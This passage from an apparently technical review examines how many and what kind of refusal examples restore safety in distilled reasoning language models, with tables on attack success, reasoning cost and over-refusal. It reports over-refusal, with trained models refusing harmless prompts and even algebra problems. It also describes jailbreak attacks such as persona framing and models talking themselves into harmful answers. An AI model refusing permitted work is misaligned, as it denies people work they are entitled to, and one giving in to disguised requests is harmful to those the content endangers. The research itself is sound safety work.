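The eight-example result can be discounted for two reasons. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama-8B answered 59.1% of StrongREJECT requests safely before repair, so it may have picked up some refusals during distillation. SAFEPATH also teaches only an opening sentence, which should take less data than teaching a complete refusal. But the ten DirectRefusal examples that worked on s1.1-7B weren't much more demanding, because they all share the same one-sentence trace.

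The unit of dose matters as well. Bianchi and colleagues' 1,000 examples and Yong and Bach's 50 are exactly the same share of their training sets:

$$\frac{1{,}000}{21{,}000} = \frac{50}{1{,}050} \approx 4.8\%$$

The s1.1 recipe needed a twentieth as many safety examples as the recipe from Bianchi and colleagues. Safety examples made up the same share of the training examples in both recipes, but a far smaller share of the tokens in s1.1, because its traces run to thousands of tokens, while Bianchi and colleagues cut every example off at 512.

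The rest of the training set may explain more of the difference than the student's earlier training. Alpaca consists of everyday instructions, many of them worded much like the harmful ones, so LLaMA had to learn which of these similar requests to refuse. In the s1.1 mix, the harmful requests look nothing like the academic problems, so a student should need fewer safety examples, even if it has never refused a request before.

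The training methods differ too. Bianchi and colleagues used LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. LoRA is closely related to QLoRA, the method with which Xie and colleagues got no improvement from a thousand direct refusals. LLaMA may therefore have needed 500 to 1,000 examples partly because the training could change so little of the model.

### The same thousand examples for chat models

Wang and colleagues come closest to giving the same safety examples to students with and without earlier safety training. They trained three Instruct models and three of DeepSeek's students on the 1,000 STAR-1 examples, once with the reasoning traces and once with only the final answers.

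| Average safety rate | Before | STAR-1 with traces | STAR-1 answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B Instruct | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

The Instruct models gained 10.7 points on average with the traces and 14.3 without them, whereas DeepSeek's students did much better with the traces. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar style of reasoning disrupts what an ordinary chat model has learned about safety, and may cause a form of catastrophic forgetting.

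All three Instruct models became safer on all four tests even with the traces, so the scores don't really show forgetting. A simpler explanation is that chat models learn more easily from examples in the format they already use. The answer-only versions may also refuse more requests of all kinds. Llama 8B Instruct's answer-only version reached 99.6% on WildJailbreak, but these tests contain no harmless requests, so they can't detect over-refusal.

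With the traces, the Instruct models averaged 93.1% and DeepSeek's students 92.7%. The earlier safety training gave no visible advantage with 1,000 examples, but that is probably too many to reveal one. If ten examples can produce most of the safety gain, any advantage would appear at five or ten examples and disappear long before 1,000. The two groups also differ in more than safety training, since only DeepSeek's students had been trained on 800,000 distillation examples.

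### A matched pair and a placebo

Comparing Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be a start toward a matched test of relearning, but the Instruct version has also learned to follow instructions in general. One could get a cleaner pair with the method Bianchi and colleagues used, by training two copies of the same base model on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and adding 1,000 safety examples for only one of them. One could then distill both models on the s1.1 data and repair each with 5, 10, 25 and 50 safety examples.

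Examples for a placebo dose already exist. To reduce over-refusal, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite STAR-1's harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure, then had DeepSeek-R1 answer them with reasoning traces. Filtering left 915 examples, which they tested only together with the full STAR-1 set. Training s1.1-7B on ten of these examples alone would show how much refusal comes back without any refusals in the data. Some of the traces may contain reasoning about whether the request is harmful, so the test would also need a second placebo without such reasoning.

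The lack of a matched pair weakens the case for suppression more than any doubt about the exact size of the dose.

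## Experiments that keep the number of examples fixed and change their content

The effect of a thousand safety examples depends on what they contain. Zhang and colleagues, who found 100 examples too few for DeepSeek's Qwen-7B, also trained the student on 1,000 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones each time, varying the kind of response. Its average ASR afterward ranged from 4.0% to 63.3%, and the higher figure was the same as before this training.

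### Six kinds of response

Zhang and colleagues collected responses to the same 4,000 disguised requests in six ways. DeepSeek-R1 first responded with its default prompt, then with the RealSafe prompt, which other researchers wrote. The RealSafe prompt tells R1 to look for legal and ethical risks as it thinks and to refuse clearly if it finds any. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a stricter prompt that tells R1 to refuse immediately, to consider no other way of fulfilling the request even if it is framed as fiction, and to open the answer with "Sorry".

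GPT-4o wrote two further sets, one with short traces about whether the request is harmful and the other with checklists that have a yes or no for each of eight kinds of harm. The last set pairs every request with an empty trace and the same one-sentence refusal.

The table gives the ASR averaged over plain questions and the two attacks, PAP and PAIR. Qwen3-14B is a newer reasoning model from Alibaba. The lengths are apparently in tokens.

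| Response to harmful requests | Average length | DeepSeek's Qwen-7B | DeepSeek's Llama-8B | DeepSeek's Qwen-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 63.3% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| R1, default prompt | 566 | 38.0% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 58.0% |
| R1, RealSafe prompt | 435 | 14.7% | 10.7% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| R1, stricter prompt | 397 | 6.7% | 6.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o, short trace | 155 | 7.3% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
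| GPT-4o, checklist | 176 | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Empty trace | 17 | 63.3% | 34.7% | 26.7% | 1.3% |

Neither the number of examples nor the amount of safety text explains the ranking. R1's default responses are the longest, yet they did much worse than the other sets with written traces. GPT-4o's short traces did about as well as R1's strict ones, which are two and a half times as long.

The smaller differences mean little, because changing the teacher shifts ASR by about as much. Qwen-7B's ASR rose from 6.7% to 14.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced R1 under the stricter prompt, and from 7.3% to 14.7% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o for the short traces. The stricter prompt still did better than the default one with Gemini as the teacher, but by 15 points instead of 31.

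The six sets also don't contain exactly the same requests, because Zhang and colleagues used a classifier to remove unsafe responses before drawing the thousand examples for each set. R1 probably gave more unsafe responses to the most persuasively disguised requests under its default prompt. If so, the default set contains fewer of those requests.

Even so, the number of refusals alone can't explain differences this large. On the dose curve *R(n)*, with an ASR of zero as the ceiling, the same student would have a *k* of about 360 for the checklists, 450 for the strict traces and 1,960 for the default ones. No finite *k* would fit the empty traces. So *k* depends on both the student and the kind of example, which is one more reason not to compare doses between studies that used different examples.

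### Hesitation over how a request is framed

To find out why training on R1's default responses improves safety so little, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model check the responses for five risky patterns. The reasoning trace may not identify the harm, may include harmful details, or may reach a conclusion that the answer contradicts. The other two patterns are "strong vacillation", in which R1 weighs whether to provide the harmful content itself, and "weak vacillation", in which it rejects that content but considers going along with the persona, story or format around it.

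In one example of weak vacillation, a user asks how to hire a hitman and requests replies from two characters, including an unscrupulous "Hackerman". R1 rules out giving real instructions, then tries to work out how Hackerman should behave without them.

A response like this reveals no dangerous information, so a safety classifier tends to keep it. The classifier in this study removed most examples of the other patterns, but the share of examples with weak vacillation doubled from 33% to 66%.

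Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen-7B on sets of 250 examples. Removing every risky pattern except weak vacillation didn't improve on the classifier's selection. Removing weak vacillation as well cut the ASR from 45.0% to 21.0%, a difference too large to plausibly be chance, even on 50 questions. They conclude that weak vacillation teaches a student to comply partially. R1 stops before the harmful part, but a student that has learned to go along with a disguised request may not.

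Examples with weak vacillation might instead be useless but harmless. Zhang and colleagues kept the total at 250, so they replaced each hesitant example they removed with a clean refusal. If two thirds of the classifier's selection hesitated, at most about 85 of its 250 examples were clean, compared with all 250 in the final set. This student did poorly with 100 examples in the size comparison, so the extra clean refusals might account for much of the gain. Training on only the clean examples from the original 250 would show whether the hesitant ones did any damage.

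Filtering also discards most of R1's default responses, since only 6.6% had none of the five patterns. A better prompt avoids most of that waste.

### When 28,000 responses made students less safe

A different group, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), removed ambiguous refusals without adding clean ones, so their study bears on whether the ambiguous ones do damage. Their paper, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, aimed to make models refuse harmful requests in more languages. The student models weren't undergoing reasoning distillation, so the study shows what models can learn from refusals, but not how training on mathematics makes them stop refusing.

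The teacher was o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. It responded to 28,190 prompts in ten languages, and the students learned only from its final answers. They trained with LoRA for two passes through the data. GPT-4o judged their answers to 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages. The table shows the share of unsafe answers and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Student | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, all responses | Unsafe, simple refusals only | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, all responses | GSM8K, simple refusals only |
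|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

All three students gave more unsafe answers after training on the full set, and Gemma's rate rose by 16.6 points. Repeated runs confirmed the increase for Gemma, which averaged 19.7% unsafe answers, and for Qwen3-8B, which averaged 8.6%. Llama's four runs averaged about 12.4%, essentially its rate before training, so they don't confirm an increase. Training all of Gemma's parameters instead of using LoRA gave a similar rate, 19.8%, so LoRA didn't cause the increase.

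Another model classified 57.2% of o1-mini's responses as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" responses, which are technically safe but engage closely with the harmful subject. One boundary response is a long, balanced reply to a question about whether Hitler had some good ideas. The students may have learned this style and applied it to the wrong questions. After training, Llama gave a list of precautions when asked about sending anthrax by post, although o1-mini had refused the same question outright.

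When trained on only the 16,115 simple refusals, Llama and Qwen3-8B became safer than they had been before training, and Gemma's loss of safety was less than half as large. But besides the boundary responses, this change also removed 2,734 responses that the classifier had put in neither group. That category includes answers that comply with a harmful request, and Qi and colleagues showed that a handful of examples of obedience can undo a model's safety training. The smaller set also had 43% fewer examples, so the models were trained correspondingly less, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues report no run on a random sample of the same size.

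Still, the two studies partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Both runs in the multilingual study included the same simple refusals, so a lack of clean examples can't explain why the full set did worse. In the weak vacillation test, both sets had 250 examples, so less training can't explain the improvement. Together, the studies make it more likely that ambiguous refusals do harm, though a different confounder could explain each result.

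The mathematics scores fell by 4 to 9 points whether or not the students became safer. Gemma lost both safety and accuracy, while Llama lost accuracy but became safer when trained on simple refusals. Gemma's result is hard to reconcile with the broad trade-off claim, which implies that refusals should increase as reasoning ability falls. Zhang, Liu and colleagues interpret the lower scores as evidence of catastrophic forgetting. Alternatively, the students may have learned to write shorter solutions from o1-mini's brief refusals. Training them on a placebo set of brief, harmless answers would help distinguish these explanations.

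### Why an empty trace works in some students

Training on the empty traces had no effect on DeepSeek's Qwen-7B, roughly halved the ASR of its Llama-8B and Qwen-32B, and almost eliminated harmful answers in Qwen3-14B. The failure in Qwen-7B is surprising because inserting an empty trace before each answer makes the same model much safer without any training. In *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), this raised its share of safe answers from 36.4% to 99.7% on StrongREJECT and from 49.6% to 89.2% on WildJailbreak.

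The examples of successes and failures that Zhang and colleagues examined suggest how both results can be true. A student trained on empty traces leaves the trace empty when it recognises a request as harmful. Otherwise it begins to reason as usual, and may comply. If *e* is the share of harmful requests for which the student leaves the trace empty, then

$$\text{ASR} = e\,a_{empty} + (1-e)\,a_{written}$$

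where *a*empty is the ASR after an empty trace and *a*written is the ASR after a written one. Jiang and colleagues' result suggests that *a*empty was close to zero before any safety training. The 1,000 examples could therefore help mainly by raising *e*, since they never show a written trace that ends in a refusal. Qwen-7B's ASR on plain questions was 60% before training and 62% after it, so *e* presumably stayed near zero.

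The harmless examples may have kept it there. The 1,000 refusals, at 17 tokens each, total 17,000 tokens, while the 100 harmless examples include R1's full traces and total about 143,000. Almost 90% of the training tokens therefore taught the student to keep writing traces.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-14B, to respond with or without reasoning, and put an empty trace in the examples without reasoning. When a user turns thinking off, the software inserts the empty trace and the model responds directly (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). The safety examples therefore only had to teach Qwen3-14B when to use a mode it already had.

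Qwen3-14B seems to have learned to use that mode too widely. After the safety training, its score on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, dropped from 63.9% to 25.9%, while its AIME score stayed at 80.8%. Alibaba reports a LiveCodeBench score of 63.5% for Qwen3-14B with thinking on, and 31.3% for the larger Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The retrained Qwen3-14B scored as if thinking were off for code but on for mathematics. DeepSeek's Qwen-32B showed the reverse pattern, falling from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500 with no loss on LiveCodeBench. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often either student left its trace empty, so this explanation is an inference from the scores.

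Training on refusals without traces can also make DeepSeek's Qwen-7B safer. When Wang and colleagues trained it on an answer-only version of STAR-1, its average safety rate rose by 34 points, compared with 48 for the full examples. Any of three differences could explain why this worked when Zhang and colleagues' fixed sentence did not: Wang and colleagues' answers vary in wording, their learning rate was apparently twice as high, and their training set had no harmless examples to reinforce writing traces.

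Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen-7B on far more direct answers, 40,000 from GPT-3.5. The model then answered 95.2% of StrongREJECT requests safely, compared with 53.4% after training on SafeChain, which has the same instructions but R1-style traces. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5% with the direct answers but was 39.6% with the traces. Training on so many examples without traces probably taught the model to stop reasoning, which made it safer but worse at programming.

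### Whether the reasoning or the format matters

Three of the four students in Zhang and colleagues' comparison had no refusal training before distillation. Results from those three are better evidence about how a reasoning model learns to refuse than about how it loses that behavior. They are still useful for testing what each explanation implies about the content of safety examples.

A thousand refusals with empty traces did not help Qwen-7B. This is evidence against the simplest version of the coverage explanation, in which the student only needs to see that some requests get a refusal. A narrower version, in which the student has to see written traces that end in refusals, could still be right.

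According to the self-jailbreaking explanation, good examples should include an excuse and a rejection of it. R1's strict traces sometimes do, such as the excuse that the user might just be curious. GPT-4o's short traces and checklists mostly omit this step and work about equally well, so students evidently don't need examples of rejecting excuses. The damage from weak vacillation fits the explanation better, since a student that gives weight to a fictional framing is already close to using it as an excuse.

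The failures that remain after training differ in kind. In one, the student works through its checklist and then accepts the user's claim of an educational purpose, much as self-jailbreaking predicts. In another, a student trained on the strict traces concludes that it must refuse and begins its answer with an apology, but then gives the harmful instructions, even though no excuse in its trace led to them. These are single examples, and nobody has counted how common each kind is.

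The version of the suppression hypothesis that In and colleagues defend predicts that an explicit harm check will help. The short traces and checklists both include such a check, and both work. But training on the thousand DirectRefusal examples made s1.1-7B almost completely safe, even though their one-sentence trace has no harm check. s1.1-7B had earlier safety training and wasn't tested against attacks that adapt to its replies, so a check may still matter for the other student models.

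Alternatively, the examples may have to match the format the student uses when it answers. A student that always writes a trace would need refusals that follow a trace, even a very short one, while an ordinary chat model would need refusals without one. This would explain why DirectRefusal worked on s1.1-7B, why empty traces did little for DeepSeek's Qwen-7B, and why Qwen3-14B was an exception. It also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that removing the traces from STAR-1 helped the Instruct models on average but lowered the safety of DeepSeek's 1.5-, 7- and 8-billion-parameter students by 36, 14 and 5 points.

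Format can't be the full explanation, because R1's default and strict responses share a format, yet Qwen-7B's scores differed by 31 points depending on which set it was trained on. Format also doesn't explain why a student was unsafe to begin with, since examples in the right format could either restore a suppressed habit or teach a new one.

Repeating Zhang and colleagues' empty-trace run with DirectRefusal's sentence inside the trace would separate the effect of format from that of reasoning. If Qwen-7B's ASR fell to the level seen with short traces, format would be enough. If it stayed near 63%, the student would need some reasoning about harm.

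## What the added examples cost in reasoning and in wrongly refused requests

A thousand safety examples can halve a student's reasoning accuracy or leave it almost unchanged. Huang and colleagues, who introduced the term "safety tax" for reasoning models, trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 direct refusals. Its average over AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500 fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the chat model that s1.1-32B was trained from. A thousand SafeChain examples, which include full reasoning traces, lowered the average only to 56.3%. Wang and colleagues report that training on STAR-1 lowered the reasoning accuracy of DeepSeek's five students by 1.1 points on average. Zhang and colleagues found that the reasoning of DeepSeek's Qwen-7B stayed stable with 100 to 2,000 safety examples.

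The choice of safety data can't explain all of this, because Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the same STAR-1 examples and the model's average fell by 17.1 points. In the table, a dash means the main text gives no token limit. Each study averages over its own set of tests.

| Study | Student | Safety examples | Learning rate | Tokens allowed per problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
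| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal, 1,000 | 5×10⁻⁵ | – | 63.4% → 32.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain, 1,000 | 5×10⁻⁵ | – | 63.4% → 56.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, 1,000 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 5,000 | 57.8% → 18.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | STAR-1, 1,000 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 5,000 | 57.8% → 40.7% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | R1-ACT, 959 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 5,000 | 57.8% → 21.1% |
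| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek's Qwen-7B | STAR-1, 1,000 | 1×10⁻⁵ | – | 60.4% → 57.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek's Qwen-32B | STAR-1, 1,000 | 1×10⁻⁵ | – | 74.8% → 76.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek's Qwen-7B | Strict traces, 1,000 | Apparently 5×10⁻⁶ | 30,000 or more | 58.4% → 58.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek's Llama-8B | Strict traces, 1,000 | Apparently 5×10⁻⁶ | 30,000 or more | 47.2% → 41.9% |

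### Learning rate, student and data

The large losses all come from the two studies with the highest learning rate. The clearest evidence that the rate matters comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and found that those above 5×10⁻⁶ damaged the student's reasoning without making it any safer.

The number of updates adds to the difference. Wang and colleagues made 40 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Xie and colleagues' training could move the parameters about five times as far if they used the same batch size, or about forty times as far if they used the s1 batch size of 16.

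The students also differ in how long they were distilled, but a long distillation doesn't seem to protect a student's reasoning. DeepSeek's Qwen-32B was distilled for longer than s1.1, which had only 315 updates, yet its GPQA score fell from 55.6% to 40.4% when Huang and colleagues trained it on direct refusals at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵.

At the same rate, SafeChain examples lowered that student's score by only two questions out of 198, whereas s1.1-32B lost 7 points and LIMO-32B lost 8. Huang and colleagues conjecture that SafeChain did less damage because its traces come from a DeepSeek model and resemble what this student would write anyway. But on a test this small, a gap of 6 or 7 points between students could be due to chance. A shared teacher is also evidently not enough to prevent a large loss, since s1.1-7B lost 17 points on STAR-1 even though DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the STAR-1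 traces and the ones s1.1 learned from.

The missing experiment, which would take little compute, is to train s1.1-7B on STAR-1 at 10⁻⁵ and again at 5×10⁻⁵, with the same batch size and tests. It would show how much of the 17 points the learning rate explains.

The token limit strongly affects the scores. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, s1.1-32B scored 56.7% in its developers' test, 40.0% in Huang and colleagues' and 26.7% in Xie and colleagues', where the 5,000-token limit probably cut off many solutions. But the limit probably doesn't cause the safety tax. Safety examples are short, so they should teach the student to write less, which would raise its score under a tight limit.

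Even the same training recipe can reduce reasoning accuracy by different amounts. Both groups trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal for five passes at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵. Its GPQA score ended at 35.4% in both studies, but its MATH-500 score fell 42.8 points in one (from 91.6% to 48.8%) and 18.2 points in the other (from 92.6% to 74.4%). Differences in batch size or in how the graders extracted answers could explain the gap.

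### Lost ability or unanswered problems

Some of Xie and colleagues' scores look more like missing answers than weak reasoning. On GPQA, where questions have four options, the students trained on DirectRefusal and R1-ACT scored 25.8% and 24.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, guessing should score a little over 10%, but the R1-ACT student scored 4.3%. A score that far below guessing suggests that the student usually gave no answer the grader could mark.

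The R1-ACT examples suggest a plausible reason. In 859 of the 959, the request is harmful, the trace ends with a fixed sentence saying that no further consideration is needed, and the answer section is empty. A student model that applies this pattern to a chemistry question will score zero on it, even if it knows the answer.

Something similar may have happened with direct refusals. Xie and colleagues found little overlap in wording between the student's answers to MATH-500 problems before and after the training. They attribute this to students repeating stock safety phrases from their training data. If "I should not answer this question!" now appears in traces about algebra, the student is either refusing to solve the problem or answering it without any working.

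They don't report how often this happens, although searching the outputs for the sentence would take minutes. The count matters because a refused algebra problem lowers measured reasoning accuracy but is over-refusal, and the student's reasoning ability might be intact. One could check by starting the student's trace with an ordinary opening line, much as Jeung and colleagues inserted a safety sentence, and seeing whether accuracy recovers.

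### How the loss changes with dose and wording

Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 direct refusals. Accuracy was 56.6% with 100 examples and fell to 16.4% with 600. They don't name the test in the text, but it is probably MATH-500, on which accuracy was 10.2% with the full 1,000 examples. If so, the model scored 81.4% before this training, and the first 100 examples lowered its accuracy by about 25 points. If the figures are instead averages over all four tests, the model started at 57.8%, and the first 100 examples lowered its accuracy by only about one point.

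Because of that ambiguity, the side effects of adding only a few safety examples are unknown, and the paper reports no reasoning scores for the students trained on ten examples. The ten-example result would be much more impressive if tests showed that those students could still do mathematics.

In a second sweep, they kept the total at 600 examples and replaced a growing share of them with rewritten versions. They prompted s1.1-7B to restate each example's trace and refusal in its own words, and kept the original if the rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or included comments about the rewriting task. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewritten examples to 66.4% with all of them rewritten.

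The last point of the first sweep and the first point of the second seem to describe the same condition, 600 original direct refusals, yet one is 16.4% and the other 29.0%. The February 2026 version of the paper doesn't explain the difference. The sweeps may use different tests or be separate runs. If they are separate runs, results can vary by more than 12 points between runs, so the smaller effects in the paper mean very little.

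The main effect of rewriting is too large to dismiss on those grounds. With the full datasets, rewriting raised average accuracy from 18.5% to 48.7% for DirectRefusal and from 21.1% to 42.3% for R1-ACT, but by only 3.4 points for STAR-1. The average safety rate fell by 3 points for DirectRefusal and didn't change for R1-ACT.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the loss comes from a mismatch between the safety data and the student's own way of writing. But rewriting DirectRefusal also makes the traces more varied. The original set repeats one sentence in all 1,000 traces, so the student is trained on it 5,000 times over five passes. The rewritten set has no single phrase for the student to memorise and repeat in response to every request. Having a different model paraphrase the sentence in 1,000 ways would add variety without matching the student's style, and so would separate the two effects.

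All three students trained on rewritten data still lost at least 9 points. The only version of s1.1-7B with no measured loss was trained on rewritten refusals with QLoRA, and it averaged 59.2% on reasoning. The QLoRA run with the original refusals can't be used for comparison because its row repeats the untrained student's safety scores, so it is unclear whether the rewriting or QLoRA preserved the reasoning.

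### What "no loss" can mean

A claim of no loss depends on how small a loss the test could have detected. If a student answers a share *p* of *N* questions correctly, then two independent runs have to differ by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{N}}$$

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy assumed | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
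| AIME 2024, one attempt each | 30 | 40% | 25 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 40% | 9.6 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 80% | 5.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,102 | 50% | 1.3 points |

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a loss if the true loss is about 14 points on GPQA or 7 on MATH-500.

These figures somewhat overstate the margin because both runs answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right. If *d* is the share of questions on which the two runs disagree, the margin is 1.96√(*d*/*N*). When they disagree on 20% of GPQA questions, this is about 6 points. The papers generally report only total scores, so readers can't calculate this narrower margin.

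In the STAR-1 results, for example, Wang and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter student lost 3.0 points and the 32-billion-parameter one gained 1.3. When Zhang and colleagues tested the published versions of both models on a partly different set of tests, the pattern reversed, with the smaller model scoring 0.5 points above the untrained student and the larger one 2.9 points below.

On these assumptions, the average loss of 1.1 points over five students has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is consistent with anything from a true loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 1.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems but counts as much in the average as MMLU-Pro, which has 12,102.

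The MMLU-Pro scores alone are more informative, because only this test is precise enough to detect a two-point loss. After training on STAR-1, the scores changed by −1.3, +0.5, +0.3, +0.4 and +1.2 points, from the smallest student to the largest, so no student with 7 billion parameters or more scored lower. This is good evidence that training on 1,000 safety examples can cause little or no loss in reasoning. It doesn't establish the same for long competition problems, which depend more on the extended traces that safety data might disrupt.

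All six of Zhang and colleagues' safety sets lowered Qwen-7B's MATH-500 score, by 1.6 to 3.6 points, which looks like a small but systematic loss. But all six comparisons use the same score of 93.0%, from a single run of the student without safety training. If that run scored high by chance, all six losses are exaggerated. Repeating it several times would help more than testing a seventh safety set. The flat accuracy curve Yong and Bach plot for joint mixing should also be read with these margins in mind.

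### Limiting how much the student changes

Low-rank training is the simplest way to reduce the cost. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained DeepSeek's Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B on DirectRefusal, once with all parameters and once with LoRA. LoRA leaves each weight matrix *W* frozen and adds a correction built from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

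*B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows, and *α* sets the scale. With a rank *r* of 4, the correction to a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 32,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

Full fine-tuning made both students safe but less accurate. With LoRA at rank 4, the best 7-billion-parameter versions matched or slightly beat the untrained student on AIME and two programming tests, and did slightly worse on GPQA. They scored about 3 points lower on safety than the fully fine-tuned version. The 14-billion-parameter student showed a small but persistent loss of accuracy.

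Xue and Mirzasoleiman saved a version of the model after each of ten training passes, and their claim about the smaller student applies to the best of these. Choosing the best version by its test score overstates the result, because the top score is partly luck. Their comparison of ranks 1, 4, 8 and 64 on the larger student is more convincing. Reasoning accuracy generally fell as the rank rose.

Their explanation is that refusal depends on only a few directions in the weights, while full fine-tuning changes many more, including ones that reasoning uses. But STAR-1 trained all of its students' parameters, at a lower learning rate, and the students lost little reasoning ability. A low-rank update is therefore not the only way to keep the damage small, and it may work mainly by limiting how much the weights change.

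LoRA isn't always enough either. The three students in the multilingual study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues lost mathematical accuracy despite training with LoRA.

Lee and colleagues combine LoRA with safety data that the student writes itself. They justify this with a decomposition. Let *p* be the student's distribution over replies to a prompt before the repair, and let *q* be the probability that such a reply passes a safety filter. Let *p*⁺ be the same distribution with the rejected replies removed. For any source of safe replies *r*,

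$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\ln q + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The first term applies to every safe dataset. This term is close to zero for a mathematics problem, where nearly every reply passes, and about 0.97 for requests that the student answers safely 38% of the time, as s1.1-7B does on StrongREJECT. The second term is the extra distance from using someone else's replies, and it is zero only if the data are the student's own safe replies.

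In their method, ThinkSafe, harmful prompts are given to the student with an added instruction to refuse, and harmless prompts are given as usual. Llama Guard removes unsafe replies, and the student trains on the rest. The instruction changes the replies a little, so the second term is not quite zero. Lee and colleagues also caution that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that accuracy will be preserved.

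They used LoRA to train with every method, which makes the comparison a useful check on the large losses above. The table shows results for three of their seven student models.

| Student and training | StrongREJECT, harmful answers | XSTest, harmless prompts refused | Reasoning, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen-7B | 63.6% | 1.2% | 69.2% |
| with DirectRefusal | 33.6% | 43.6% | 67.6% |
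| with STAR-1 | 47.9% | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| with ThinkSafe | 41.9% | 0.4% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek's Llama-8B | 54.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| with DirectRefusal | 0.6% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| with STAR-1 | 3.5% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| with ThinkSafe | 26.5% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3% | 0.8% | 74.5% |
| with DirectRefusal | 3.2% | 32.0% | 74.3% |
| with STAR-1 | 5.8% | 6.8% | 74.6% |
| with ThinkSafe | 0.3% | 2.8% | 77.2% |

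Direct refusals lowered accuracy by no more than 5 points in any of the seven students, compared with 39 for s1.1-7B under full fine-tuning. A small drop can also mean that the training did little. STAR-1 lowered Qwen-7B's accuracy by only one point here, but the student still gave harmful answers to nearly half the requests. ThinkSafe preserved Llama-8B's accuracy but left it far less safe than STAR-1 did. Accuracy losses can be compared fairly only between students that are about equally safe, and few of these are. Qwen3-4B is the best case for ThinkSafe because its safety and accuracy both improved.

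These experiments give the mismatch explanation mixed support. Unfamiliar data can severely damage reasoning, but high perplexity doesn't predict when it will. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety data written by DeepSeek's smallest student, its reasoning fell by 22.6 points even with LoRA. Imitating a weaker reasoner can't explain all of that, because the drop would leave it at about 42%, below the 54% of the model it was imitating. Lee and colleagues also measured each dataset's perplexity for the student, which is lower when the text is more predictable. STAR-1 had a perplexity of 7.35 for Qwen3-1.7B and ThinkSafe's data only 1.55, yet the student scored 65.0% after training on STAR-1 and 64.4% after ThinkSafe, both close to its original 64.9%.

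Two other methods train the student on replies it generates during training, so the replies stay close to its current behaviour. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes a reply, and a frozen copy of itself, which sees the instruction to refuse, corrects it token by token. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, a safety classifier provides the reward. On one small student, Qwen3-0.6B, both methods kept reasoning accuracy, which was 45.0% before training and 45.7% after. Self-distillation was about as safe as ThinkSafe, and GRPO was less safe. Self-distillation took 37 hours of training and GRPO took 21, while ThinkSafe took about 3 including data generation.

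### Refusing harmless requests

Measured over-refusal after safety training ranges from almost none to most of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and reasoning scores don't predict it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B lost less than one point of reasoning accuracy when trained with LoRA on direct refusals, but it then refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts. Xue and Mirzasoleiman evaluated only safety and reasoning, so their recommendation to use LoRA with direct refusals doesn't account for over-refusal, the most likely drawback of that method.

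Including harmless examples in the training set greatly reduces over-refusal. When Zhang and colleagues trained DeepSeek's Qwen-7B without any, over-refusal reached 54.7%. With 100 harmless examples alongside the 1,000 harmful ones, it was at most 12.0% for the same kinds of trace, but the average attack success rate rose from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%.

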